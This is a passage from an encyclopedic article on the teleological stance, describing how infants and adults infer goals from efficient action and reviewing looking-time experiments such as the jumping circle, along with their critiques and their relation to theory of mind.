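# The teleological stance: how observers infer goals from efficient action, and where the inference fails

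## How an action can reveal its goal

The teleological stance is a way of interpreting behaviour in which an observer treats an outcome as an action's goal if the action is an efficient way to achieve it in the agent's situation. The developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed the idea in the 1990s to explain how infants who cannot yet talk, and who may not yet understand that other people have beliefs, still seem to grasp what other people's actions are for. They think adults also rely on this stance much of the time.

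Suppose a friend is pouring water from a bottle into a cup. This fills the cup, empties the bottle, makes the cup cooler or warmer, and puts some water where she could measure it or keep it for later. Any of these results could be her goal. She may also just like playing with water, or be filling the cup as a step towards drinking. Csibra and Gergely (2007) use this example in *'Obsessed with goals'* to point out that there may be nothing in the pouring itself that shows which of these is her goal. Even so, people usually know the goal at once.

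### An inverse problem in both directions

Csibra and Gergely argue that finding the goal of an action is an inverse problem. The evidence in such a problem fits many possible causes, so the observer has to add an assumption to choose among them, and the quality of the answer depends on that assumption. Vision works the same way. Infinitely many arrangements of objects in space could cast the same flat image on the retina, and the visual system reaches a single answer only by adding assumptions. One of them is that light comes from above, which helps to decide whether a shaded patch is a bump or a dent. This works well in sunlight, but the assumption is false when the light comes from a lamp on the floor, and it doesn't help when light comes evenly from all sides.

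Observers also face the reverse problem of predicting an action from a known goal. If a friend says she is making coffee, an onlooker expects her to fetch water and heat it. She could instead design and build a new coffee machine, or plant a coffee bush in the garden. Both would eventually produce coffee, so the goal alone does not rule them out. A theory of action prediction has to explain why these options seem silly without assuming from the start that they are.

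Inferring a goal from an action is harder when the observer considers more possible goals. An animal that cares only about things like food and shelter can check the action's result against a short list, and if nothing matches, it need not infer a goal. Humans pursue many kinds of goals, including some that bring benefits only much later or as steps to something else, and they can learn new goals by watching. In another of Csibra and Gergely's kitchen examples, a friend pours fresh coffee from one cup into another, washes the empty cup, pours the coffee back, washes the other cup, and keeps repeating this. Each step is familiar, but the sequence seems pointless until the onlooker notices that the coffee is now cool enough to drink. Because this result explains the sequence, the onlooker learns both a goal (cooling coffee quickly without diluting it) and a way to achieve it. Csibra and Gergely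 know of no other species that works out new goals this way, and they speculate that the human tendency to look for goals in nearly everything is an adaptation for learning what tools and procedures are for.

### Three elements and one principle

The assumption that does the work in their account is efficiency. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, describe the stance as a system that relates an action, a goal state and the situational constraints. The constraints are the facts about the surroundings and the agent's body that make some means available or cheap and others not. What ties the elements together is the efficiency principle, which the two psychologists also call the principle of rational action. Gergely, in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, a conference paper from 2003, splits it into two claims:

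- actions serve to bring about future goal states;
- agents bring those states about by the most efficient action open to them in their situation.

An interpretation of an action as goal-directed is well formed if and only if it satisfies the principle that agents pursue goals efficiently. If the behaviour is a needlessly roundabout way to reach the outcome, the observer has no grounds yet for calling that outcome a goal.

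Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, offers an intuitive test for an action: would we expect the agent to do it if it were not needed? Pulling the cork out of a wine bottle is a means to getting wine only if the bottle contains some. Even then, we would not expect anyone to do it while all the glasses on the table were still full. The same hand movement can therefore serve a goal in one situation but not in another.

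Since the three elements have to fit each other, an observer who knows two of them can work out the third. Csibra's wine bottle will do for all three inferences:

- *From goal and constraints to action.* Someone wants wine and the bottle has a cork in it. She will look for the corkscrew. If the bottle is already open, she will just pour.
- *From action and constraints to goal.* Someone is pulling at a cork. She is after what is in the bottle, and an observer can tell this without waiting to see the bottle open.
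- *From action and goal to constraints.* Someone who wants the wine drills a corkscrew into a bottle whose neck is out of view. There must be a cork in it, or the drilling would make no sense.

In *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003) used animated figures to test whether infants infer unseen goals and hidden obstacles.

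In his lecture slides, *Origins of Mind*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill treats goal tracking as planning in reverse. A planner starts from an outcome G, finds that some means M is a best available way of bringing G about, and adopts M. An observer starts from the fact that someone has adopted M, looks for an outcome G that M is a best available way of bringing about, and concludes that G is a goal of the action.

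Reasoning backward from an action to its goal narrows the possibilities but doesn't always leave only one. If the friend in the kitchen only wanted to empty the bottle, tipping it into the sink would have been easier than aiming at a cup, so that goal is unlikely. Filling the cup and drinking both remain possible. In other cases, efficiency doesn't distinguish between the possible goals. Csibra and Gergely note that hammering may be as good a way to make sparks as to drive in a nail. To infer that the goal is to drive in the nail, the observer has to know that somebody is building a wooden house, since making sparks wouldn't help with that.

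### Looking times, and what counts as efficient

Infants cannot answer questions, so much of the evidence about them comes from how long they look. In a habituation experiment, researchers show an infant the same event repeatedly until she looks at it much less than she did at first, and then they change something. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Violation of expectation technique* describes the common design, in which the infant then sees two variants of the event, one that obeys the principle under test and one that breaks it. If she looks longer at the one that breaks it, the researchers conclude that it went against her expectation. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) gives a conceptual overview of the method. Infants might simply look longer at whatever is new, but Gergely and Csibra's best-known experiment, with an animated circle that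 jumps over a barrier, addresses this by making the efficient test event the one that looks newer. Paulus (2022) thinks infant psychology should abandon the method because it rests on too many questionable assumptions and its findings are inconclusive. Even if one doesn't go that far, the interpretation carries a risk, because the experiment measures only looking time and researchers have to infer an expectation about efficiency from it.

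A second worry is that infants may be following a simpler rule, that things take the shortest path. The psychologist Paul Harris suggested this to Gergely, and the early experiments could not rule it out because the efficient route was always also the shortest. Csibra and Gergely reply in *Teleological understanding of actions* (2013) that a path can only be the shortest path *to* somewhere, so an infant who expects it has already picked out an end point. Gergely also reports an experiment that separated distance from effort. Twelve-month-olds watched a rectangle travel to a circle through the only gap in a wall, which was sometimes wide and sometimes so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze through with visible effort. Then the wall had two gaps, a narrow one on the direct route and a wide one that required a detour. The infants looked longer when the rectangle squeezed through the narrow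 gap than when it took the detour. On the usual reading, they had expected it to take the longer route to save effort.

A control group in the same study is harder to interpret. For these infants, part of the wall was missing during habituation, so the rectangle could have gone round, but it squeezed through the narrow gap anyway. In the test they showed the opposite pattern and looked longer at the detour. Gergely sees two possible explanations: the infants may have thought the rectangle had a fixed habit of going straight, or they may have assumed that something they had not noticed made the straight route the sensible one. The second explanation is a natural use of the theory, since the observer infers a missing constraint, but it conflicts with another inference the theory allows. For Schachner and Carey (2013), an action that is an inefficient means to a possible goal is evidence against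 that goal, whereas an observer who supposes a hidden reason keeps the goal and changes the constraints. The efficiency principle allows both inferences and gives no basis for choosing between them. Schachner and Carey bring up dance and ritual in this context. People all over the world regularly watch both, and they are hard to explain if observers infer goals by looking for an outcome that the movements achieve efficiently.

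Estimating accurately how much effort an action takes would require detailed knowledge of bodies and of the energy that movements use. Csibra and Gergely suggest that infants instead rely on rough substitutes, such as the length of the path or the number of steps, and refine them as they learn what human bodies can do. Until then, their expectations will sometimes be wrong.

### Goals without beliefs

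The name of the teleological stance echoes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) defines the intentional stance as a strategy for predicting what a system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it and working out what it would rationally do given them. Both stances assume that agents act sensibly, but an observer taking the teleological stance judges an action against the world as the observer takes it to be, while one taking the intentional stance judges it against the world as the agent believes it to be.

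Csibra and Gergely, in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), use the question of why the chicken crossed the road to distinguish two kinds of explanation. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by a state of the world that comes after it, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a state of the chicken's mind that comes before it. Because most beliefs are true, an observer who considers only the facts will usually make the same predictions as one who considers what the chicken believes. The predictions can differ when the agent is mistaken or pretending. Suppose a man goes to the fridge for milk that his flatmate has already finished. An observer who considers only the facts can't explain the walk, because it won't get him any milk. An observer who also takes into account the man's belief that there is milk in the fridge can see the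 walk as an efficient way to get it.

Csibra and Gergely think children come to attribute beliefs and desires by extending a system they already have. The goal state becomes the content of a desire and the constraints become the contents of beliefs, while the principle of rational action stays the same. They compare this to the step from real to complex numbers, which mathematicians introduced so that every real number would have a square root. Just as someone who has learned about complex numbers still does ordinary sums with real ones, adults don't need to think about an agent's beliefs unless they have some reason to suspect those beliefs are false.

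Infants who succeed on a task about efficient action may be doing so without attributing beliefs, or they may be attributing beliefs that happen to match reality. Csibra and Gergely acknowledge that success on such a task does not distinguish between these possibilities. In their 1998 paper, they proposed testing people with autism, who often have trouble attributing mental states. If the teleological stance were just a shorthand for talk about minds, these people should have trouble attributing goals as well. Csibra later cited studies in which people with autism attributed goals to animated shapes just as typical children do. This supports the idea that the two abilities are separable, though it doesn't show which of them a typical one-year-old is using.

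The dispute has become sharper for somewhat older children. A post on the site Cognition and Culture, *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, discusses an experiment by Buttelmann and colleagues with 18-month-olds. Somebody moves a toy from one box to another, and an adult then tries to open the first box, which is now empty. The toddlers help him open the empty box if he was there when the toy was moved, but if he was not, they open the box containing the toy. The boxes and the toy are in the same places both times, so a toddler who considered only the present facts would seem to have no reason to help differently. Buttelmann and colleagues conclude that the toddlers represent what the adult believes, but Priewasser and colleagues offer a teleological explanation of the same behaviour.

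### Two other routes to a goal

Observers can infer goals from clues other than efficiency. Csibra and Gergely compare teleological reasoning with two other mechanisms that psychologists have proposed, and examine what each assumes to solve the inverse problem of inferring a goal from an action.

An action-effect association is a learned link between an action and the result that has usually followed it. It works in both directions, so seeing the action calls up the result and knowing the result calls up the action. Inferring goals this way assumes that people do the same things for the same ends, and in the same way, as before. This is quick and usually right for routines. It fails when the action is new, because the observer has nothing to recall, and when the situation rules out the usual method. An observer with only associations expects a friend to fill the coffee machine from the tap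 even if the water is off, and would not predict that the friend will use mineral water instead. Associations are also poor at choosing among several familiar effects. Running regularly makes people sweat, so associations alone don't explain why an observer who sees someone sprint towards a bus stop should think of the bus and not the sweat.

Simulation means understanding another's action by running one's own action planning without moving. The observer predicts an action by asking what she would do in the other person's place, and finds a goal by asking what desire would make *her* act that way. This assumes that the other agent has roughly the observer's own body and preferences, which is usually reasonable between two humans. Sommerville and Woodward found that infants more readily attribute goals to actions they can already perform, which gives simulation some support. Unlike association,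 simulation can produce predictions for situations the observer has never met. But it helps little when the agent is not human, or when the observer has never done the action or could not do it. Infants attribute goals to boxes, balls and flat shapes on a screen, and it is hard to see what a one-year-old would simulate in those cases.

For an ordinary human action, teleological reasoning and simulation are nearly impossible to tell apart, as Csibra and Gergely acknowledge. The observer normally takes the most efficient means available herself, so asking what she would do is a good way to find the efficient action. Butterfill builds on this in *Origins of Mind*. He accepts the teleological stance as a description of what infants compute, and conjectures that nine-month-olds compute it by running motor processes in reverse, without reasoning from beliefs about means and ends. This would explain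 why young infants' grasp of goals so often depends on what they can do themselves. It doesn't fit the experiments with animated shapes, which he explains by a perceptual sensitivity to things that move as if alive.

Csibra and Gergely think that the three mechanisms complement each other. Each can give the right answer when a friend loads coffee into a coffee machine: this action usually ends in coffee, the observer would do the same if she wanted coffee, and coffee justifies the effort given what the observer knows about the machine. Association is the fastest and can supply a first guess for the other two to check. Teleological reasoning is slower but works for unfamiliar agents and goals, and the observer can store its results as associations for next time. They consider it a mistake to ask which mechanism is basic, and think experiments should determine how much each contributes as children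 develop. This view is sensible, but it makes the teleological part of the theory harder to test. When an infant correctly predicts what a familiar person will do with a familiar object, any of the three mechanisms could have produced the prediction. Showing that it was teleological reasoning and not the other two requires an unfamiliar agent or a new action, which is one reason so many of the experiments use shapes on a screen.

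### When the means are opaque

Teleological reasoning requires knowledge about the agent and the situation, and an observer who lacks enough of it will attribute the wrong goal or predict the wrong action. This failure matters most when the observer wants to learn how to do something. For example, someone might watch the friend make coffee in order to make it themselves later. She leans forward as she spoons in the coffee, smiles at the smell and hums a tune. The learner can't use association or simulation to separate the useful parts of an unfamiliar action from the rest. They need a causal analysis that shows which elements are necessary for the result, and Csibra and Gergely say that teleological reasoning could provide one.

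A footnote to the same passage limits the claim. If the observer cannot make out the causal properties of the means, "even teleological reasoning will fail in this task". To judge that an action is efficient, the observer has to compare it with alternatives, which requires knowing what they would have led to. Someone who understands kettles knows that the water would have boiled without the humming. But if they don't know what the third button on the coffee machine does, they cannot tell whether pressing it was essential or useless.

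An observer may know the goal of an action without knowing how the action achieves it. In one of Csibra and Gergely's examples, a friend operates a machine that the observer has never seen before, and a cup of coffee appears at the end, or the friend says that she is making coffee. The observer now knows what the machine is for but has little idea which of the friend's movements made it work. If the useful result lies in the future, the observer may be unable to infer even the goal. A person setting a trap catches nothing while the observer is watching, and an observer who does not understand the mechanism cannot work out what it would efficiently bring about.

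Csibra and Gergely propose teaching as the remedy. They hypothesise that humans evolved a habit of showing children what matters in an action, so that children can learn methods they could not have worked out by watching alone.

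## The circle that jumps over a barrier

In the best-known test of the teleological stance, an infant sees two circles and an obstacle on a screen, and everything that could explain the movement is in view. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) designed the test in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* to find out whether one-year-olds can work out what an agent would sensibly do next once its situation has changed.

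The animation starts with a small circle on one side of the screen, a large circle on the other and a rectangle between them. The circles contract and expand in turn, as if responding to each other. Then the small circle starts moving by itself, jumps over the rectangle and comes to rest against the large circle. The small circle starts on the left in some trials and on the right in others. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, describe the display in detail and report that adults typically think the small circle's goal is to reach the large one.

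Once the infants had grown bored with the jump, the experimenters removed the rectangle and showed them two new events. In one, the small circle made its familiar jump with nothing in the way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle, which it had never done before. The 12-month-olds looked longer at the familiar jump. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues later found, in *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999), that nine-month-olds also expect the efficient action but six-month-olds do not.

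Simpler accounts of how infants take in the animation predict different results. An infant who had memorised the movement would look longer at the straight path because it is new. An infant who had registered only where the small circle ends up would have no reason to look longer at either event, because both end with the circles touching. Looking longer at the jump makes sense if the infant had connected jumping with both the rectangle and the place beyond it, so that jumping seemed unnecessary once the rectangle was gone.

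Infants might simply find a jumping circle more fun to watch than a sliding one. To test this, a control group saw the same circles make the same movements, but with the rectangle behind the small circle, so from the start the circle was jumping over nothing. These infants then looked about equally long at the same two test events, so the jump was not more interesting in itself. The control display also contained all the signs of life in the first display, including self-started movement and turn-taking, so those signs were not enough for the infants to form an expectation about what the circle would do next.

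### Knocked balls and moving boxes

Some psychologists proposed that infants attribute goals only to things they have recognised as human, for instance by a face or a hand. Others thought that infants must first recognise an agent, meaning something that can move by itself. Csibra and Gergely hold that infants need neither step and can attribute a goal to anything whose behaviour satisfies the efficiency principle. In their view, infants learn only gradually that goals usually belong to people and other things that move by themselves.

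The 1999 study tested this by hiding the source of the movement. A ball flew in from off screen on a curved path, as if thrown, passed over a rectangle and landed next to a target. The rectangle varied in height between trials, and the ball always flew just high enough to clear it. When the experimenters removed the rectangle, 9- and 12-month-olds looked longer at the old curved flight than at a new straight one. In the control version, the rectangle hung in the air, which left a straight path open underneath. The height of the flight still varied with the height of the rectangle, but the infants showed no expectation in the test. Varying an action to match the surroundings is therefore not enough, because the variation also has to be a good way of reaching the end point.

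A critic could reply that infants assume things move by themselves unless they see otherwise. Biro and colleagues therefore let infants see the push. A yellow circle rolled in and hit a small red circle, which at once flew over the obstacle and landed beside a large blue one. The 42 infants, all about 12 months old, watched until their average looking time over three trials fell below half its initial level. In the test they again looked longer at the unnecessary curve than at the straight path (F(1, 40) = 4.61, p < 0.05). They still expected the red circle to take the efficient route, even though they had seen something else set it moving. But the result doesn't settle whose goal they had in mind. They may have thought the yellow circle was sending the red one to the blue one, much as a person throws a ball into a basket.

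A second experiment in the same paper gave less tidy results. This time 83 infants of the same age watched the red circle roll straight to the blue one with nothing in the way. That is the most efficient path, but it is also what any ball would do after a push. For half of the infants, the red circle moved off as soon as the yellow one touched it. For the others it waited half a second, which made it look as though it had started by itself. Every infant then saw three test events, all of which began with the same contact:

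- *Jumping*: an obstacle stood in the way, and the red circle went over it to the blue one.
- *Bumping*: the obstacle stood in the way, and the red circle rolled into it and stopped.
- *Hopping*: there was no obstacle, and the red circle made the same jump anyway.

The experimenters reasoned that infants who attributed the goal of reaching the blue circle should find bumping odd, while infants who saw a ball rolling after a push should find jumping odd. The results matched neither prediction. The infants who had seen the immediate launch looked about equally long at all three events. They did not seem to expect a knocked ball to run into a wall, which is surprising if infants first try to explain movement physically and turn to goals only when that fails. The infants who had seen the delayed launch looked longest at the hop and did not distinguish between jumping and bumping.

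Biro and colleagues suggest, in an explanation they admit they thought of only afterwards, that the delayed launch was compatible with two goals. The red circle might have been going to the blue circle or getting away from the yellow one. Jumping fits the first goal and bumping fits the second, since a circle that stops at the obstacle has still got away. To find out whether different infants had settled on different goals, they calculated how much longer each infant looked at the hop than at the jump, and how much longer than at the bump. The two differences correlated strongly (r = 0.825), and Biro and colleagues conclude that individual infants had kept both goals open. The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because both differences include the same looking time for the hop and so tend to rise and fall together anyway. Even if an infant's three looking times were unrelated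 and varied equally, the correlation would be 0.5.

In these experiments, self-propulsion matters less than the theories had proposed. Infants can attribute a goal to an object without evidence that it moves by itself, as long as it keeps adjusting its path efficiently. When the behaviour is ambiguous, self-propulsion makes infants more likely to look for a goal.

Kamewari and colleagues tested younger infants, aged 6.5 months, on a version of the barrier task with real objects. The infants attributed a goal to a person and to a humanoid robot, but not to a moving box. Csibra noticed that the box had taken exactly the same route every time, so he repeated the experiment with a box that sometimes went round the obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. He reported in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008) that infants of that age now attributed a goal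 to the box. He concluded that infants do not need to recognise an agent by its appearance, and that variability is the most important behavioural cue for identifying an agent with a goal.

This seems to conflict with the hanging rectangle, where the ball varied its flight and the infants attributed no goal. But the box varied its route only among efficient ones, which is useful evidence of a goal. A box that always turns left at an obstacle may have a mechanism that makes it turn left, but if it reaches the same place by going around either side, the place explains more of its behaviour than the direction of the turn does.

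Another group of studies tested whether infants who see something repeatedly approach one of two toys expect it to follow that toy when the toys swap places. Biro and colleagues review several versions with objects that look nothing like people. Luo and Baillargeon found that 5.5-month-olds attributed a goal to a box that moved by itself. In a study by Shimizu and Johnson, infants attributed a goal to a faceless oval only if it also reacted to what happened around it and turned on its axis before setting off, which looked to adults like making a choice. Biro and Leslie found that the older infants in their study, up to 12 months, attributed a goal to a wooden rod if it moved by itself and had a noticeable effect on the toy. The youngest, at six months, also needed to see it reach the toy in varied ways. *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects* (Huang, He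 and Chiang, 2025) reports a similar conclusion for one-year-olds. Infants don't seem to begin attributing goals to objects at a single age. Younger infants pass some versions of the task and fail others, depending on how much evidence of a goal the display offers.

### Endings and obstacles out of sight

The jumping-circle experiment tests only whether infants can predict an action from its goal and the constraints. In the 2003 experiments by Csibra, Biro and colleagues, infants had to infer a goal they never saw an agent reach.

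Infants watched a small ball cross the screen with a bigger ball behind it. The small ball went through a narrow gap between two barriers. The big ball was too large to fit, so it went around them and continued in the direction the small one had gone as it left the screen. Adults see this as a chase, although the infants were not shown a catch before the tests. In one test, the experimenters widened the gap until the big ball could get through. Csibra reports that 12-month-olds looked longer when it took the old detour than when it followed the small ball through the gap. In another test, the experimenters revealed the part of the screen where the balls had gone. The small ball stopped there, and the big one either stopped beside it or went past it and off the screen. The infants looked longer when the big ball went past.

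The same study also tested whether infants can infer a constraint. A ball jumped while passing behind a screen, which hid whether there was anything to jump over. If the ball was acting efficiently, there must have been an obstacle, so infants who inferred one should be surprised to find the space empty. The looking times of 12-month-olds fitted this prediction. Nine-month-olds failed to infer either the unseen goal or the hidden obstacle, even though infants of that age succeed with the jumping circle. Infants seem able to judge an action when everything is in view a few months before they can infer what is missing.

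Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-Month-Old Infants Represent Probable Endings of Motion Events*, addressed two weaknesses in the test with the revealed ending. The large ball moved further when it went past than when it stopped, so infants might have looked longer because there was more movement. Wagner and Carey made the ball travel for the same time in both endings. Every infant had also seen a chase, so the test couldn't show whether the chase affected their preference. They therefore added a group of infants who saw the large ball drop in from the top of the screen, bounce and go round the barrier without following anything.

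After the chase, 20 infants looked at the passing ending for 14.59 seconds on average and at the catching ending for 11.03 seconds. Fifteen of the 20 looked longer at the passing ending. The 23 infants in the other group showed no clear preference, with 12 looking longer at the ball going past. This replicates the original result, but the evidence is thin. The difference in the chase group was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.035), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Wagner and Carey justify this test by saying that they were repeating an earlier study. A more serious problem is that the difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable. That difference is needed to show that infants derived the ending from the beginning, and finding a clear preference in only one group does not establish it. Wagner and Carey call the ability fragile.

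They also tried a longer chase, in which the large ball followed the small one back and forth across the screen without getting any closer. Adults still saw intentional chasing, but they thought the large ball was following the small one, not trying to catch it. Infants did not distinguish between the two endings. That seems right, because a ball that keeps its distance gives no reason to expect a catch. But the result raised a question that Wagner and Carey thought the theory had left open. Gergely and Csibra had suggested that infants start looking for a goal when they see something reach the same outcome repeatedly or by different means. An infant who has never seen the outcome cannot use either clue, so she must use some other clue to recognize that the chase has a goal.

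### Is it only the shortest path?

A simpler explanation for much of this would be that infants expect every object to take the shortest path. Csibra and Gergely reply correctly that a shortest path needs an end point, but an infant might identify an end point without thinking of it as anything's goal. The control groups provide more direct evidence against the simpler explanation. If it were right, infants who had seen the circle jump over nothing should also have looked longer at the jump in the test, but they did not.

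Two results count against an amended version of the simple rule, in which infants expect the shortest path until they learn that an object usually moves differently. This version could explain the control group, who may have learned that the circle just jumps. But the infants who saw the immediate launch had only ever seen the red circle go straight, and they still didn't look reliably longer when it hopped for no reason. And in Gergely's experiment with the rectangle that squeezed through a hole in a wall, infants looked longer at the short, effortful route than at the longer, easier one.

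The psychologists David and Ann Premack criticised the 1995 experiment on different grounds, proposing that infants expect an agent to change its means appropriately when its situation changes. Gergely and Csibra answered in 1997 that this only restates their own account less precisely, and that infants could pass the Premacks' alternative test for goal attribution by simpler means. The first point seems right, because the Premacks' proposal needs some standard that makes a straight path the appropriate change once the rectangle has gone, and efficiency is the obvious candidate. But if "appropriate" and "efficient" pick out the same action in this experiment, the experiment cannot show which of the two the infants had in mind. Its results would also fit a rule such as "go straight unless something is in the way".

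Later studies tested whether efficiency affects which goal infants attribute, as well as which path they expect. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (2012), infants watched an agent go round a wall to reach an object. When a second object appeared, they expected the agent to keep going to the first. For another group of infants, the agent swung out much further than the wall required. The wall and the object were still there, so only the efficiency of the detour had changed. If infants need to see efficient action to attribute a goal, this group should have had no expectation about which object the agent would choose. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (2016), a review, concludes from several studies that infants of 7 to 12 months may not treat an inefficient action as goal-directed.

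### Looking ahead and looking back

The looking times described so far measure how infants react to an event they have already seen. In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues instead recorded where infants looked *before* an agent moved. The agent repeatedly took the longer of two paths to its goal because something blocked the shorter one. Once the shorter path was open, the infants looked toward the longer path, the one they had seen the agent take most often.

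This result is a serious problem for the claim that infants use efficiency to predict actions. The infants had seen the obstacle and its removal, so they had the information to predict the efficient action. A theory based on action-effect associations, or simply on frequency, correctly predicts the result.

Csibra and Gergely can reply that several mechanisms work side by side, with association supplying a fast first guess. Anticipatory looks, which have to come before the agent arrives, might reflect only that guess, whereas looking time might reflect a slower judgement about whether the action made sense. Some evidence suggests that the two measures reflect different processes. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* (2012) took both from the same events. An agent moved towards one of two objects and passed under a round cover on the way, so that an infant could look ahead to where it would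 come out. The experimenters then swapped the objects. Looking times and anticipatory looks did not agree, so an infant can have an expectation by one measure but not the other.

However, the reply saves the theory by narrowing it. If anticipatory looks follow habit, infants in these experiments may be using efficiency mainly to evaluate actions they have already seen. It is also unclear whether anticipatory looks always ignore efficiency, because some of the studies behind the 2016 review's conclusion about inefficient actions tracked infants' eyes. Infants' predictions probably depend on how often they have seen the habitual path and how much time they have.

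Infants' actions can also show what they have understood. *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent* (2013) describes an experiment in which a simple shape travelled up and down along a barrier and then knocked against it repeatedly, as if trying to get through. Infants could lift the shape over. They did so less often in the control condition, where the shape passed by an opening in the barrier without using it, so nothing suggested that the barrier was keeping it from a goal. This supports the idea that infants attribute goals to shapes, without relying on how long they look.

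### Whether the infants are thinking about minds

The experimenters changed their minds about what the infants were doing. The title of the 1995 paper credits 12-month-olds with Dennett's intentional stance, which involves attributing beliefs and desires. By the time they answered the Premacks, Gergely and Csibra were calling the infants' reasoning teleological. They described it as not yet about minds, but as a precursor of the child's later theory of mind, the ability to explain behaviour by mental states.

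In their 1998 paper, Csibra and Gergely considered four ways the two kinds of explanation could be related. They might be unrelated, but then it would be a coincidence that people who accept "to get to the other side" also accept "it wanted to be on the other side". The teleological explanation might be an abbreviation of the mental one, which they hoped to test with autistic children. Infants might start by understanding intentions and learn from this that actions usually end as intended. Or, as Csibra and Gergely believe, mental explanation might develop from teleological explanation.

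Their case against starting from intentions rests largely on age. Nine-month-olds pass the test with the jumping circle, while the earliest evidence they discuss for belief and desire explanations comes from children of two to three. They add that explaining an action by a desire already requires teleological reasoning. An observer has to see that crossing the road is a sensible way of getting to the other side before she can say that the chicken wanted to be there.

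Csibra and Gergely also explain why a child would take this further step. A child who thinks only about goals and physical constraints can change what someone does only by changing the physical situation, for example by blocking the way. Once she understands that people act on what they believe and want, she can inform them, promise them things or plead with them.

The argument from age has become weaker since then. Since 2005, several laboratories have reported that infants of about 13 to 18 months respond to what an agent falsely believes. In a typical experiment, an agent puts a toy in one box, and the toy moves to another while she cannot see it. Infants look longer if she then reaches into the box where the toy really is, as if they had expected her to reach into the first one. Nine months is still earlier, so the order that Csibra and Gergely proposed may be right, but the gap is now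 a few months instead of a year or more.

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki thinks these results don't require infants to attribute beliefs. In his view, infants apply an enhanced version of the teleological stance to short stretches of behaviour. They divide what they see into goals and means, and judge whether the means are rational given the physical situation and the information the agent has had. The infant can therefore expect the agent to reach into the first box because the agent saw the toy there, without supposing that an unobservable state inside the agent is causing the reach.

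Whether this is a real alternative depends on how much "information" includes. An infant using the original stance considers only the facts, and the toy is in the second box. Zawidzki's infant has to replace the current fact about the toy with an outdated one, for this agent only. That is already much of what it means to attribute a belief, but adults also understand that beliefs last, combine with other beliefs and can influence many different actions. An experiment in which infants watch one agent reach once cannot show whether they understand any of that.

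Josef Perner and Johannes Roessler use the word "teleology" for a different idea. Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018), in *The practical other*, give the example of someone going to the cafeteria. The simplest explanation is that it would be good for her to eat and that the cafeteria has food. Together, these facts about the world are a reason for going. If the cafeteria turns out to be closed, she didn't have the reason she thought she had. Such reasons are also public, so if she has just had a knee operation and can't walk, her hunger gives somebody else a reason to fetch her food.

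For Csibra and Gergely, an action makes sense if it is an efficient means to its goal, whatever the goal is. Perner and colleagues object that this leaves out value. They think an observer understands an action by seeing what is good about its goal, and that efficiency matters because it makes the action a good way to achieve that goal. In their account, young children reason this way without considering what the agent believes. This is why children under about four, when asked where a boy will look for chocolate that somebody has moved behind his back, name the place where it really is, since that is where he has reason to go. Older children still reason this way, according to Perner and colleagues, but learn to do so from within another person's perspective.

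An argument about helping supports their view. Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, consider the suggestion that young children understand a goal as the function of a movement, in the way that pumping blood is the function of the heart. A surgeon who implants a pacemaker helps a heart to pump blood, but the heart isn't trying to do anything. Toddlers who pick up a pen that an adult has dropped seem to be helping *the adult*. If they thought only that the arm's movement had a function, it would be hard to explain why they help her. A child who sees that it would be good for the adult to have the pen has a reason to hand it over.

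This is a good account of helping, but it fits the animated circles less well. There is nothing obviously good about a small circle being next to a large one, yet nine-month-olds who watch the small circle jump still seem to treat reaching the large one as its goal. Infants might assume that the small circle likes company, though nothing in the experiment suggests this. Judging efficiency does not require that assumption, because once the rectangle is gone, the straight path is the better way to reach the large circle whether or not being there is worthwhile.

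## The reaching arm

A circle on a screen has no joints or muscles, so an infant who judges its path needs to know only where it is going and what is in the way. A human arm has a fixed length and bends in only a few places, which affects how efficiently a person can reach for something. Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (2008), in *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions*, tested whether infants need to take these facts into account. They showed six- to eight-month-olds two reaches. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes one arm that snaked its way to the object, which no human arm could do, and an ordinary arm that moved things unnecessarily.

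The infants looked longer at the ordinary arm. An adult would say that the snaking reach took more effort, since a real arm would have to break to do it. The infants' reaction makes sense if they estimated effort roughly, as Csibra and Gergely propose, from the length of the path and the number of steps. A snaking reach gets to the object in one movement, while moving something out of the way first adds a step. Neither measure depends on how an arm can bend, but this rarely misleads infants because the arms they see in daily life never snake.

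The experiment shows only which event the infants found more surprising. They may have known that arms don't bend like that and still found the pointless extra work stranger. But if they had needed to recognise a reach as physically possible before judging its efficiency, they should not have been able to judge the impossible one.

If infants estimate effort from path length, they should also tell a long detour from a short one when there is no straight route. The experiments with the jumping circle did not test this, because a straight path was always open at the end. In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, Liu and Spelke (2017) kept an obstacle in place. Twenty six-month-olds watched a red ball with a smiling face jump over barriers of various heights to reach a blue cone. Then a much lower barrier fell in its way, and the ball cleared it with either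 a low jump or the same high jump it had used for the tallest barrier. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low one for 11.4. Another 20 infants saw the ball make the same movements with nothing in its way and showed no preference, so the high jump was not simply more fun to watch. The difference between the two groups is fragile, because removing one unusual infant raised the p-value from 0.042 to 0.081.

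A third group saw the ball jump over nothing until the test, when it met a low barrier for the first time. These infants also looked longer at the high jump (12.5 seconds against 10.2). They had never seen this ball act efficiently, so they had not learned during the experiment to expect it to. In earlier studies, infants who watched a circle jump over nothing had no expectation about what it would do next, but that circle never met a new obstacle. Infants seem to expect even an apparently aimless agent to act efficiently once it meets a new obstacle.

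Liu and Spelke acknowledge that "cost" here may mean only the length or indirectness of a path. Gergely's experiment with the squeezing rectangle suggests that twelve-month-olds also consider how hard a path is to travel.

### Understanding only what one can do

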